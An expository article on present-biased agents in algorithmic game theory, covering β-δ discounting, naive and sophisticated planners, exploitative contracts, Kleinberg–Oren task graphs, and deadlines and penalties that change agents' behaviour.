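# Present-biased agents in algorithmic game theory: how time-inconsistent planning changes optimal mechanisms and contracts

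## What present bias is and why a designer should care

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. A person with this bias plans to start saving next month or to write a report on Saturday, but when the time comes, prefers to put it off again. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent because a plan that is best today stops being best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

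Most classic results on contracts, prices and deadlines assume time-consistent agents, whose preferences between outcomes at two future dates stay the same as those dates approach. An employer, lender or gym that deals with present-biased people faces a different problem. Some people will pay for help in keeping to their plans, while others will sign a contract because they expect to do something they never will.

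### Why plans reverse

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. If asked on 1 February, virtually everyone picks the seven hours. If asked again on the morning of 1 April, most people are apt to put the work off.

Exponential discounting, the usual model of impatience, cannot produce this switch. It gives a cost or benefit t days ahead the weight δ^t, where 0 < δ ≤ 1. On 1 February the two jobs lie 59 and 73 days ahead, so the agent compares 7δ^59 with 8δ^73. On 1 April it compares 7 with 8δ^14. Dividing both sides of the first comparison by δ^59 gives the second, so the agent prefers the same job on both dates. The same cancellation works for any two dates. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the converse: if the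 weight on a payoff depends on its distance from today, people always carry out their original plan only under exponential discounting. As today moves forward, the weight on every remaining date changes, and the old plan always stays best only if all the weights change in the same proportion.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called β-δ discounting, adds one parameter, β, to exponential discounting. A payoff now has weight 1, and a payoff t periods ahead (t at least 1) has weight βδ^t, with β between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 0.8 and δ = 1. On 1 February both jobs are in the future, so the agent compares 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 with 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and chooses the seven hours. On 1 April the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight still count as 6.4, so the agent postpones the work. Any β below 7/8 gives the same reversal.

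A low δ is a poor explanation for procrastination because even slight daily impatience compounds to an implausible degree over a year. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider a person who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. With exponential discounting, that person would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, and so would implausibly care about today roughly forty times as much as about a day next year. The β-δ model avoids this by using β for impatience between now and later, and δ for long-run discounting. Experiments are needed to measure β in real people.

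Strotz had already studied inconsistent plans in general when Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the β-δ formula in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. George Akerlof made procrastination a subject for economists in 1991. David Laibson, in his 1994 dissertation and a 1997 article, applied the formula to the conflict within one person, and O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper compared people who foresee that conflict with people who do not. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014), the computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren represented a project as a graph through which a biased agent moves step by step. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) extends their model by adding a principal who alters the graph to steer the agent.

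### The package

Akerlof's own example of procrastination was a box of clothes he had promised to send to his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz. For over eight months, he wrote in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), he woke each morning and "decided that the next morning would be the day". According to The New Yorker, the box left only when another friend was shipping some things to the United States and had room for it.

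Kleinberg and Oren turn the story into a calculation. Sending the package costs c in time and trouble, once. Each day without it costs x. The agent must send it on one of n days, and with no bias the best day is plainly the first, since waiting adds x and saves nothing. Now let costs that fall today count b times over, where b = 1/β. (Inflating the present by b comes to the same thing as shrinking the future by β.) Sending today feels like bc. Sending tomorrow feels like c plus one more day's loss, c + x. So the agent waits whenever

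(b − 1)c > x.

This condition does not depend on the date, so if it holds on the first day, it holds on every day until the last, when waiting is no longer possible.

Suppose c = 20, x = 1 and n = 100, and ignore the time in transit. With β = 0.8, b is 1.25 and (b − 1)c is 5, well above x, so the agent puts off sending the package until day 100. Its total cost is 120, compared with 21 if it had sent the package on day 1. The outcome is the same with a much milder bias of β = 0.95, because (b − 1)c is about 1.05, still above x. Each postponement adds only 1 to the total cost, but the agent postpones 99 times.

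### What the agent expects of itself

The agent in this story keeps believing that it will act tomorrow, even though it has been wrong every time. Whether that belief is plausible is a separate question from how strong the bias is, and the answer changes nearly every result about contracts.

Strotz and Pollak treated a person over time as a series of selves, one for each period. Today's self controls only today's action and has to predict what later selves will do, each of whom will favour their own present. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin use β̂ for the value of β that the agent expects to have in future. A sophisticated agent knows its bias exactly (β̂ = β). A naive agent thinks the bias will be gone tomorrow (β̂ = 1). A partially naive agent expects some bias but too little (β < β̂ < 1). All three weigh today's options with the true β and differ only in what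 they think will happen if they wait.

A sophisticated agent with the package reasons backwards from day 100. With β = 0.8, the agent on any given day values not sending the package immediately at 5, and it loses 1 for each day of delay. It therefore waits only if it expects a later self to send the package in fewer than five days. It would send on days 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 5, so it never procrastinates for more than four days. Starting on day 1, it sends the package on day 5, at a total cost of 25.

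A partially naive person can behave like a sophisticated one or like a fully naive one. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper, someone with β = 1/2 must give up one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person, in that order. A time-consistent person would skip the first film. A naive person compares 3 now with half of 5 next week and goes to the cinema, does the same in week 2 (5 against half of 8) and week 3 (8 against half of 13), and so misses the best film. A sophisticated person writes the report in week 2, because they foresee that they would otherwise go to the cinema in week 3 and miss the film worth 13. A partially naive person with β̂ = 0.6 also writes it in week 2, because they expect to compare 8 with 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 in week 3 and correctly predict that they would go to the cinema. With β̂ = 0.7, they expect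 to compare 8 with 9.1 and write the report in week 3, so they wait. In week 3 they go to the cinema after all, and they miss the best film, as the naive person does. The behavior changes at β̂ = 8/13, about 0.62.

Knowing about one's own present bias does not by itself correct it. Suppose the same person has a coupon for just one of the four films. Now the pleasure comes at once, and the temptation is to use the coupon too early. The naive agent expects to wait for the best film but gives in during week 3. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in during week 3, concludes that it might as well give in during week 2, and by the same logic sees the worst film in week 1. It would do better if it could commit in advance to waiting.

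### Contracts with a biased agent

In contract theory, the designer is a principal (an employer, a lender, a platform) who offers the agent a contract, a set of options with a payment attached to each. The agent signs or walks away. The participation constraint requires that the agent, when it signs, expect to do at least as well as by refusing. The incentive constraint requires that, when the time comes to choose, the agent prefer the option the principal wants it to take. A time-consistent agent has the same preferences at both points, but a biased agent's preferences can change after signing, so participation depends on what it expects to do and incentives depend on what it does. In Balzer and Young's *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), each contract contains one outcome that looks best at signing and one that the tempted agent actually picks. Sophisticated consumers judge the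 contract by the outcome they will pick, and naive consumers judge it by the one that looks best at signing.

Present bias gives a designer two instruments. A commitment device removes or penalizes a later option so that the agent's later self keeps to the earlier plan. An imaginary option is one that the agent expects to use when it signs the contract but never does. The principal includes it to make the contract look attractive, and it costs the principal nothing because it goes unused.

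A loan shows both, in an example similar to one that Balzer and Young describe without numbers. A buyer with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 wants something worth 110, to be enjoyed later, and has no savings, so every repayment cuts into that month's spending. The fixed contract requires a payment of 105 next month. The flexible contract lets the buyer pay either 100 next month or 120 the month after. At signing, all of this lies in the future and β shrinks every figure equally, so the buyer prefers paying 100 to 105, and 105 to 120. Next month, though, the buyer will compare 100 now with 0.8 × 120 = 96, and will wait. A sophisticated buyer foresees this and expects the flexible contract to mean paying 120 for something worth 110. It therefore signs the fixed contract, paying 5 more than the flexible contract's early price to avoid having the late option. A naive buyer signs the flexible contract expecting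 to pay 100, and pays 120. A partly naive buyer makes the same mistake if its β̂ is 5/6 or more. A time-consistent buyer also signs the flexible contract but does pay 100, so a lender cannot tell it from a naive buyer at signing.

The naive buyer's participation constraint holds, but it gives little protection because it rests on a false forecast. If the flexible contract were the only one on offer, the lender could ask for 109 next month or 136 the month after. The buyer would still expect to come out 1 ahead but would finish 26 behind. Balzer and Young find that, in general, a monopolist's best bait is the outcome whose value at signing most exceeds its value at the moment of choice. They also show that if people can put effort into understanding themselves, a harsher contract gives more of them a reason to do so, which can reduce the exploitation but never ends it.

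A sophisticated agent may value commitment enough to support a tax that lowers every payoff it could get. In an example from *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), an agent with β = 1/8 has three periods in which to complete a task once. In each period the task yields 3/2 with probability 3/4, and otherwise 1/4. Without a tax, the agent takes even the low payoff immediately. A tax of 1/8 on completion makes the low payoff small enough that the agent waits for a better draw. This raises its expected payoff, calculated in advance and after tax, from about 1.19 to about 1.36. An agent that believes it is time-consistent would never support such a tax.

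Two cautions apply when using present bias to explain contracts. As O'Donoghue and Rabin stress in their 2015 paper, the β in the model multiplies well-being, not money. A person with savings or easy credit can shift spending between months, so a payment may reduce their well-being at a different time from when it is made. This is why the loan example needed a buyer without savings. They also warn that behavior that looks like commitment may have another explanation. Someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be trying to avoid overeating at home, or may wrongly predict each time that one packet will be enough. Strotz asked why people do not bind themselves more often, and thought the main reason was uncertainty, since a person who may need to change plans will also pay to keep options open.

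### Whose preferences count

Whether the naive buyer was harmed depends on which of the agent's conflicting preferences we use as the standard. The usual choice is its long-run preferences, those it would have if β were 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a period 0 in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods without favouring the present. By this standard, the buyer who paid 120 for something worth 110 lost 10.

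The objection is that this sides with one self against the others, including the self that preferred to put off repayment. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and thought that weighing their interests raises the same problems as weighing the interests of different people. The alternative Pareto criterion ranks one plan above another only if no self objects and at least one gains. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider it too strict, because a single self can block a plan that nearly all the others much prefer. They add that the two standards often agree in practice.

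Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, formalize the objection by treating the selves as a society. As a benchmark, they assume that no self cares about past consumption. Suppose an agent with no present bias changes a plan to move some consumption from the first period to the second, leaving the first self indifferent. The second self gains and no self loses, yet both plans have the same long-run utility.

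This defect is limited. When β is below 1, and assuming again that selves get nothing from past consumption, long-run utility is a weighted sum of the selves' own utilities, with weight (δ(1 − β))^(t−1) on the self of period t. Every weight is positive, so maximising long-run utility never goes against a preference that all the selves share. But the weights do support the complaint about favouritism. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, the first three selves get weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.04. Peitler and Schlag instead propose rescaling each self's utility to run from 0 to 1 and adding the results. Their rule recommends consumption that rises over time, because earlier selves enjoy looking forward to later consumption while later selves get nothing from earlier consumption. They acknowledge that this result depends on the assumption about the past, and leave open whether that assumption is plausible.

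Strotz made a more practical suggestion, which was to let people bind themselves to a division of resources between two distant dates, provided the binding did not start for a couple of years. He thought they could make this division as well as any government could. He worried about choices to buy something now and pay for it much later.

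## A project as a graph: how much procrastination can cost

In the package example, an agent with β = 0.8 incurred a total cost of 120 when 21 was possible. It is hard to tell from individual examples whether some other task could be far worse, so Kleinberg and Oren represented every project as a task graph and analyzed all such graphs at once. Each node is a stage of the project, each edge is a step with a cost, and no sequence of steps leads back to an earlier stage. The agent starts at node s and must reach the goal, node t.

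### One step at a time

At each node v, the naive agent compares every path to the goal t by adding the cost of the first edge to β times the cost of the rest. It takes one step along the path with the lowest sum, then recalculates from the new node. It therefore moves to the node w that minimises c(v,w) + βd(w), where c(v,w) is the cost of the step and d(w) is the undiscounted cost of the cheapest path from w to t. The agent is naive because it assumes that it will follow this cheapest path once it reaches w. The long-run discount factor δ is 1 throughout.

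Kleinberg and Oren's first example has three paths and an agent with β = 1/2.

| Path | Cost of each step | True cost | Cost as judged at s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| s–c–d–t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| s–c–e–t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent sets off for c, planning to continue through d. At c, it compares a perceived cost of 8 + 4 = 12 through d with 2 + 8 = 10 through e, and switches to e. Its total cost is 26, the highest of any path. A time-consistent agent would go through a at a cost of 20 and never revise its plan.

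This agent must finish the project. To let it give up, Kleinberg and Oren place a reward r at the goal. The agent always values the reward at βr, because even at the last step the reward is still in the future. It quits as soon as every remaining path has a perceived cost above βr.

Suppose a project has two steps, costing 1 and then 4, with a reward of 7, and the agent has β = 1/2. At the start, the agent compares a perceived cost of 1 + 2 = 3 with a perceived reward of 3.5 and begins. After the first step, it compares a cost of 4 with the same 3.5 and quits, having incurred a cost of 1 and received nothing. A time-consistent agent would finish and gain 2. The biased agent needs a reward of 6 to start but 8 to finish, so any reward of at least 6 but less than 8 leaves it worse off than no reward. The size of the reward affects whether a naive agent continues but not which path it takes,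 because every path ends with the same βr.

### The fan

The cost ratio is the cost of the path the agent takes divided by the cost of the cheapest path. In the package example, it was about 5.7 and grew in proportion to the number of days. It can grow much faster if the job gets harder with delay.

Suppose the nodes s = v₀, v₁, …, vₙ form a chain, moving along the chain is free, and each node vⱼ also has a direct exit to the goal that costs μ^j, with μ greater than 1 but less than 1/β. At vⱼ the agent can finish now at cost μ^j or wait one step and finish at cost μ^(j+1), which it perceives as βμ^(j+1). Since βμ is less than 1, the perceived cost of waiting is lower than μ^j. This holds at every node before vₙ, so the agent goes to the end of the chain and incurs a cost of μ^n, when finishing at the start would have cost 1.

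With β = 0.8 and a job that gets 20 per cent harder each day, the agent puts the job off for 30 days and ends up doing it when it is about 237 times as hard as at the start. An agent with a milder bias still procrastinates if the job gets harder more slowly. With β = 0.95 and a job that gets 5 per cent harder each day, the job is about 131 times as hard when the agent does it after 100 days.

These figures apply to jobs that the agent cannot drop, such as a tax return or an urgent repair. If it could drop the job and the reward at the goal were 50, the agent with β = 0.8 would put the job off until day 21 and then quit. It would have spent nothing, but it would have missed the gain of 49 available on the first day.

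### Why very large waste needs a fan

Kleinberg and Oren proved that the cost ratio can be exponential in the number of nodes n only if the graph contains a large fan. A k-fan is a chain of k nodes, each joined to one extra node, the hub. A graph contains a k-fan as a minor if, ignoring the direction of the edges, it can be turned into a k-fan by deleting nodes and edges and merging nodes joined by an edge. For every λ > 1 there is a fraction ε > 0 such that every sufficiently large graph with a cost ratio above λ^n contains a k-fan as a minor with k at least εn.

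The proof gives each node a rank, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much further the node is from the goal than the start s is. The rank of a node v is the smallest non-negative whole number j for which d(v) ≤ (1/β)^j d(s), so nodes no further from the goal than s have rank 0.

One step can raise the rank by at most 1. The agent moves from v to w only if c(v,w) + βd(w) is no more than d(v), since it could always take the cheapest path instead. This implies that d(w) ≤ d(v)/β and that the step costs at most d(v). Suppose the total cost is exponentially larger than d(s). The path has fewer than n edges, so at least one edge must have an exponentially large cost, and the node it leaves must have a rank proportional to n. The agent must have passed through every lower rank to reach that node.

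For each rank, consider the cheapest path to t from the last node of that rank on this stretch of the agent's route. After its first node, the path never meets the stretch again, because its nodes have the same rank or a lower one, while the agent's later nodes on the stretch have a higher one, and returning to an earlier node would create a cycle. The route therefore has exits to t at a number of points proportional to n. Merging the exit paths into a hub and shrinking the pieces of route between them gives the fan.

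The converse does not hold. If waiting is free and every exit costs the same, a fan does no harm. A project designer should look for a long series of chances to finish, each costing more than the one before.

Kleinberg and Oren left open how large the cost ratio can get in a graph with no large fan. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) showed in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* that if a graph contains no k-fan as a minor, for k of at least 2, the cost ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2), however many nodes the graph has. With β = 0.8 and no 5-fan, the agent's total cost is at most about 1.95 times the minimum. The bound is tight, since a fan with k − 1 chain nodes and exit costs that rise by a factor of 1/β at each node reaches it. Their proof marks each node where the agent leaves the cheapest path. Each departure can multiply the cost ratio by 1/β, but only until the abandoned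 path meets the agent's route again, and k − 1 departures whose abandoned paths have not yet rejoined the route would form a k-fan.

### How many ways to go wrong

A designer usually faces agents whose β is unknown or varies. Although the number of routes through the graph may be huge, Kleinberg and Oren showed that naive agents with different values of β use few of them.

At any node, the perceived cost of a step, c(v,w) + βd(w), is linear in β, so the values of β for which a given step has the lowest perceived cost form a single interval. An agent follows a path only if its β lies in the interval of every step on that path. In the three-path example, agents choose c over a when β is below 2/3, and at c they choose d over e only when β is above 3/4. No β satisfies both conditions, so every agent with β below 2/3 goes to c planning to continue to d, then chooses e instead.

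To count the paths, let β rise from 0 to 1. Each time the agent's path changes, at least one edge drops out because β has passed the upper end of its interval, and that edge is never used again. Each path can therefore be matched to a different edge, so there are at most as many paths as edges. A graph with n nodes and no cycles has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the number of paths is O(n²), meaning it grows no faster than a multiple of n². Kleinberg and Oren also constructed graphs in which the number of paths grows this fast. If a project has 20 stages and each stage can lead directly to any later one, there are 262,144 routes from start to goal, but a naive agent will take at most 190 of them, whatever its value of β.

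A designer facing an unknown mixture of people therefore has only a short list of paths to consider. The designer can find the values of β at which behavior changes, work out the cost of each path, and weight it by the share of people in each interval. If β is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 in the three-path example, a third of the people have a total cost of 26, the rest have a cost of 20, and the average is 22. When there is a reward at the goal, each path also has one cut-off value of β, and people on that path with a lower β quit. The list does not determine which graph would suit the whole population best, a problem Kleinberg and Oren left open except in the simple case of dividing a single task into pieces.

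When β is exactly at a changeover, the model doesn't determine which path the agent takes. An agent with β = 2/3 is indifferent between a and c at the start, and its total cost is 20 or 26 depending on how it breaks the tie. In *Inconsistent Planning*, Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021) built a graph in which tie-breaking alone produces exponentially many different total costs, and they proposed that the agent break ties at random. In their example, writing a set of reviews costs 6, each day's distraction costs 3, the deadline is Friday and β = 1/2. Each day from Monday to Thursday, until it writes the reviews, the agent compares a cost of 6 for writing them now with a perceived cost of 3 + 6/2 = 6 for waiting a day, and tosses a coin. It finishes on Monday with probability 1/2 and on Friday, at a total cost of 18, with probability 1/16. Its average total cost is about 8.8.

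Dementiev and colleagues proved that computing the full distribution of costs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, though the mean and variance are easy to compute. How much this matters in practice depends on the graph. If two first steps differ in their immediate cost, they tie at no more than one value of β, and few people will have exactly that value.

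### Planners who know their bias

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the goal. At node u it picks the next node v that minimises c(u,v) + βC(v), where C(v) is the total cost its later selves will incur from v onwards, mistakes included. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that such an agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the minimum on any graph.

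The proof is by induction. Suppose the bound holds at v, the next node on the cheapest path from u, so that C(v) ≤ d(v)/β. The agent may choose another node w, but only if c(u,w) + βC(w) is no more than c(u,v) + βC(v), which is at most c(u,v) + d(v) = d(u). Since c(u,w) + βC(w) is at least β times the agent's total cost from u, that total is at most d(u)/β, so the bound also holds at u. The bound is tight, because even a sophisticated agent will wait if a job costs 1 today or slightly less than 1/β tomorrow.

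On the fan with β = 0.8 and μ = 1.2, the sophisticated agent would act at the last node, wait at the one before, and keep alternating back to the start. It therefore either finishes immediately at a cost of 1 or waits one day and finishes at a cost of 1.2. The naive agent's cost on the same graph was 237.

An agent that foresees its own procrastination can end up with a higher total cost than one that does not. Suppose β = 1/2 and the agent has two routes. The first costs 100 now and leaves a small job, which costs 1 if the agent does it immediately and 1.9 if it waits one more step. The second costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects to do the small job immediately, so it compares 100.5 with 100.9 and takes the first route. It then delays the job, which brings its total cost to 101.9. The sophisticated agent knows it will delay, so it compares 100.95 with 100.9 and takes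 the second route, at a total cost of 201.8. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the ratio of the sophisticated agent's cost to the naive agent's can come arbitrarily close to 1/β.

The guarantee also fails if the agent underestimates its bias even slightly. Suppose β̂ is a little above the true β, and μ is between 1/β̂ and 1/β. At each node of the fan the agent waits, because μ is below 1/β, and it expects to act at the next node, because μ is above 1/β̂. With β = 0.8, β̂ = 0.85 and μ = 1.2, its total cost is 237, the same as the naive agent's. An agent that overestimates its bias, with β̂ below β, never incurs more than 1/β̂ times the minimum cost. Most people seem to be too optimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a survey by the economist Stefano DellaVigna in which several kinds of evidence suggest that people underestimate their own bias.

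When there is a reward at the goal, a sophisticated agent never starts a project that it will later abandon. But it can respond oddly to the size of the reward. Let β = 1/2 and suppose the first step costs 3. The agent can then finish immediately for another 3, or delay at no cost and finish later for 5.

- With a reward of 9, the agent knows that if it postponed, it would give up when faced with the 5. That rules out postponing, so it finishes promptly at a total cost of 6.
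- With a reward of 10, it would be willing to pay the 5 in the end, so after the first step it would postpone. Seen from the start, the project now has a perceived cost of 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 against a reward worth 5, and the agent never begins.
- With a reward of 11, it begins, postpones, and pays 8.

Kleinberg and colleagues built graphs in which rewards that work and rewards that fail alternate exponentially many times. They also found that changing β can move a sophisticated agent off a path and then back onto it, so the counting argument for naive agents does not apply to sophisticated ones. How many different paths sophisticated agents can take remained an open question.

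If the steps bring pleasure instead of cost, the ranking of the two types reverses. A naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one can get an exponentially small share. For example, on a fan graph where the reward for stopping grows with each step, the sophisticated agent stops at the first exit and takes the smallest reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema coupon example shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

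### Bias that changes from day to day

With a constant β, the agent in the fan either acts at once or waits until the very end. Most people put a task off for a while and then do it on a day when their bias is weaker. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) models an agent who draws a new bias at every step, independently and from a fixed distribution. The bias is b = 1/β, as in the package calculation, and the agent is still naive.

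One example from the literature is a student whose homework gets twice as hard each day as the lecture fades from memory. On any day the student has no bias (b = 1) with probability 1/3 and a strong bias (b = 3) with probability 2/3. The student does the homework on the first unbiased day, which is about the third day on average. The expected cost still grows quickly with the number of days available, because each day the probability that the homework is still undone falls by only a third while its cost doubles. With ten days available, the expected cost is about 26 times the cost of doing the homework on the first day.

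To find the worst possible task for a given distribution, Gravin and colleagues translated the problem into one about prices. Suppose the cheapest way to finish from the current node costs d. Each option open to the agent costs w now and leaves a cheapest remaining cost of d′, and the agent minimises bw + d′. That is the same as maximising

b(1 − w/d) − d′/d.

A buyer who values an item at b and chooses from a menu of lottery tickets solves this same problem. The chance of winning is 1 − w/d, the share of the work the agent escapes today, and the ticket price is d′/d, the growth in what remains. Roger Myerson's 1981 theorem on optimal auctions implies that a seller who knows only the distribution of b can do no better than offer the item at a single fixed price. Gravin and colleagues showed that the theorem also covers the expected cost of procrastination. At each step of the worst task,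 the agent can therefore only finish now or do nothing today and face a larger job tomorrow. This is the fan again, with exit costs that depend on the distribution.

The translation also gives a simple test for whether the expected cost ratio can grow exponentially. Let z be the most that a seller could earn on average from one fixed price, which is the maximum over b of b times the probability that the agent's bias is at least b. Over n steps the expected cost ratio is at most 1 + z + z² + … + z^(n−1). If z is below 1, the ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − z), however long the project lasts. If z equals 1, the ratio is at most n. If z is above 1, there are tasks in which it grows exponentially. A bias spread evenly between 1 and 3 has z = 1.125, so it can lead to exponential waste, while one spread evenly between 1 and 2 has z = 1. The student is free of bias one day in three but still has z =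 2, so some good days do not rule out exponential waste if very bad days are common enough. The test assumes that each day's bias is drawn independently, so it does not cover people whose bad days come in runs.

### Tasks in which waste grows slowly

The fan is so costly because delay makes the remaining job harder than it was at the start. Gravin and colleagues found that if the cheapest remaining cost never rises above its starting level, the cost ratio is at most n for any distribution of bias, because no step the agent takes costs more than the cheapest way of finishing from that point. Marathon training meets this condition, since a runner who misses a run loses some fitness but never falls below the level of a beginner.

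Even if the remaining cost can never rise, the ratio can still grow in proportion to n for an agent whose bias is constant. Suppose a skier can buy skis for 1 or rent them for 0.2 each weekend. With β below 0.8, the skier rents every time and pays 6 over a season of 30 weekends, while buying at the start would cost 1. If the bias varies, occasional days when it is weak are enough to stop the ratio from growing this way in tasks of this kind. A skier with the student's distribution of bias would pay at most 3 times the minimum on average, however long the season.

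Many everyday problems satisfy the milder of these conditions automatically. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2020) studies tasks in which the agent must collect a set of items that meets some requirement, such as books that cover a list of topics. At each step the agent makes a plan, takes the lowest-cost item in it, and plans again. Finishing with some items already in hand never costs more than starting from nothing, so an agent that takes k steps has a total cost of at most k times the minimum.

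Procrastination still raises costs here, but less severely. Suppose an agent must cover 30 topics. A thick book that covers all the remaining topics costs 6 to read, and a thin book on a single topic costs 1. With β = 0.8, reading a thin book now and the thick one later seems to cost 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, which is less than 6. The agent therefore reads one thin book after another and pays 30 in total instead of 6. Fomin and colleagues proved that every large cost ratio in this class of problems contains such a staircase, just as every exponential ratio in a general graph contains a fan. The exact limits depend on the task. For example, if no book covers more than d topics and all costs are whole numbers, the ratio is at most d times the minimum cost.

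They also showed that any cost beyond 1/β times the minimum comes from changing the plan along the way. The agent's first plan costs at most 1/β times the minimum, because its perceived cost is no higher than that of the cheapest plan, and perceived cost is always at least β times true cost. An agent that could take only items from plans it had already made would stay within a factor of 1/β of the minimum, even if it didn't know it was biased.

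## Deadlines, penalties and rewards: redesigning the project

In an example from Kleinberg and Oren, a student takes a three-week course and must complete two small projects by the end, in whichever weeks they like. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, because the student still attends class, a week with one project takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Finishing the course brings a reward of 16. With β = 1/2, the student always values that reward at 8.

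In week 1, doing nothing now and one project in each of the other weeks has a perceived cost of 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5. Starting a project immediately has a perceived cost of 6.5, so the student waits. In week 2, doing one project now and one later has a perceived cost of 4 + 4/2 = 6, but leaving both to the last week has a perceived cost of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so the student waits again. In week 3, doing both projects costs 9, which is more than the reward's perceived value of 8, so the student drops out after incurring a cost of 2 and gets no reward. A time-consistent student would finish at a cost of 9, for a net gain of 7.

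The instructor can prevent this by making the first project due at the end of week 2, which deletes the task graph's node for "two weeks gone, nothing done". In week 2 the student can do one project, at a perceived cost of 6, or both, at 9.5. They do one, finish the other in week 3 and gain 7. The deadline also lowers the reward needed to get the student to finish the course from 18 to 12.

A sophisticated student would not need the deadline. They would foresee dropping out in week 3 if they arrived with nothing done, so they would do a project in week 2.

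Deleting options never helps a time-consistent agent. Such an agent follows the best path, so a deletion either leaves that path in place and changes nothing, or removes it and leaves the agent with a path that is no better. But a biased agent may also respond to options it will never carry out. Here, the prospect of doing both projects in week 3 made waiting in week 2 attractive.

### Paths the agent needs but never takes

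If a designer goes further and deletes everything except the one path the agent should follow, the agent may no longer reach the goal. Kleinberg and Oren give an example in which the agent reaches the goal in the full graph but not in any smaller part of it.

Suppose the reward is 20 and β = 1/2, so the agent continues as long as the perceived cost is at most 10. The first step costs 4 and leads to a fork. The demanding branch costs 11 immediately and nothing afterwards. The easier branch costs 4 and then 9.

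- At the start, the demanding branch gives a perceived cost of 4 + 11/2 = 9.5, so the agent begins, planning to take it.
- At the fork, the demanding branch costs 11 right now, which is too much. The easier branch has a perceived cost of 4 + 9/2 = 8.5, so the agent switches to it.
- The last step costs 9, which is still below 10, and the agent finishes.

If the designer removes the demanding branch, the project has a perceived cost of 4 + 13/2 = 10.5 at the start, and the agent never begins. If the designer removes the easier branch, the agent gives up at the fork. The agent finishes only when both branches are available, because it starts out planning to take the demanding branch and then takes the easier one.

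Kleinberg and Oren call a part of the graph a motivating subgraph if the agent reaches the goal in it, and a minimal one if no smaller part of it is motivating. They proved that every minimal motivating subgraph consists of the path that the agent follows plus a set of bypasses, which are detours that leave the path and later rejoin it. Each node has at most one outgoing edge that is not on the path.

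The proof works by deleting edges that the agent's plans never use. An edge that lies on no bypass can be deleted because no plan the agent makes along its path includes it. If two edges leave the same node and neither is on the path, the agent's plans only use the one with the lower-cost route onward, so the other can be deleted too. This leaves each node with at most two outgoing edges, so a minimal motivating subgraph with 20 nodes has at most 38 edges, whereas a project of that size can have up to 190. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a subgraph.

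### How hard it is to choose the deletions

Tang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a project contains a motivating subgraph for a given reward is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for this problem could also be used to solve a large family of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Even approximating the smallest sufficient reward is hard when the designer can delete any edges. Albers and Kraft (2018) proved in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reward less than √n/3 times the minimum, where n is the number of nodes. For a project with 900 nodes, that is a factor of 10.

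They also found a simple algorithm that guarantees a factor of 1 + √n. It chooses a single path in one of two ways and deletes everything else.

If the bias is moderate, the algorithm keeps the path with the lowest total cost, d. The perceived cost on this path never exceeds d, so a reward of d/β is enough. No set of deletions can work with a reward below d, because the perceived cost at the start is always at least βd. The algorithm's reward is therefore at most 1/β times the smallest possible. If β is very small, the algorithm instead keeps the path that minimizes the cost of the most costly step, since an agent that barely considers the future cares mainly about the cost of the next step.

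The first of these guarantees makes the hardness result less important in practice. With β = 0.8, keeping only the cheapest path requires a reward at most 25 per cent above the minimum, however large the project is. The required reward can be 10 times the minimum only if β is below 1/10.

### Penalties instead of prohibitions

A designer can also discourage a step without forbidding it. In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) let the designer raise the cost of any edge. They assume the designer gains nothing from the penalties, as when a late fee goes to charity. A penalty larger than the reward has the same effect as deleting the edge, so penalties are at least as powerful as prohibitions.

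In the course example, the instructor could replace the deadline with a penalty for submitting nothing by the end of week 2. The student's perceived cost is 5.5 for waiting and 6 for starting, so any penalty above 0.5, in the same units of effort, makes the student start and avoid the penalty.

Albers and Kraft showed that if the designer knows which path the agent should take, an efficient procedure can keep the agent on it. The procedure works backwards from the goal and adds a penalty to each exit from the path, just large enough to make leaving look slightly worse than staying. The agent never leaves, so it never incurs a penalty. The remaining difficulty is choosing the path. If the designer deletes options instead of adding penalties, the problem stays hard even when the designer already knows the best path.

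Penalties can reduce the reward the designer must offer by a factor of up to 1/β. Albers and Kraft built a project in which the reduction comes arbitrarily close to this limit. For β = 1/2, the project is a very long series of tiny steps that cost at least 8 in total. At every stage the agent can move, at no cost, to a shortcut where a single step costing 2 finishes the project.

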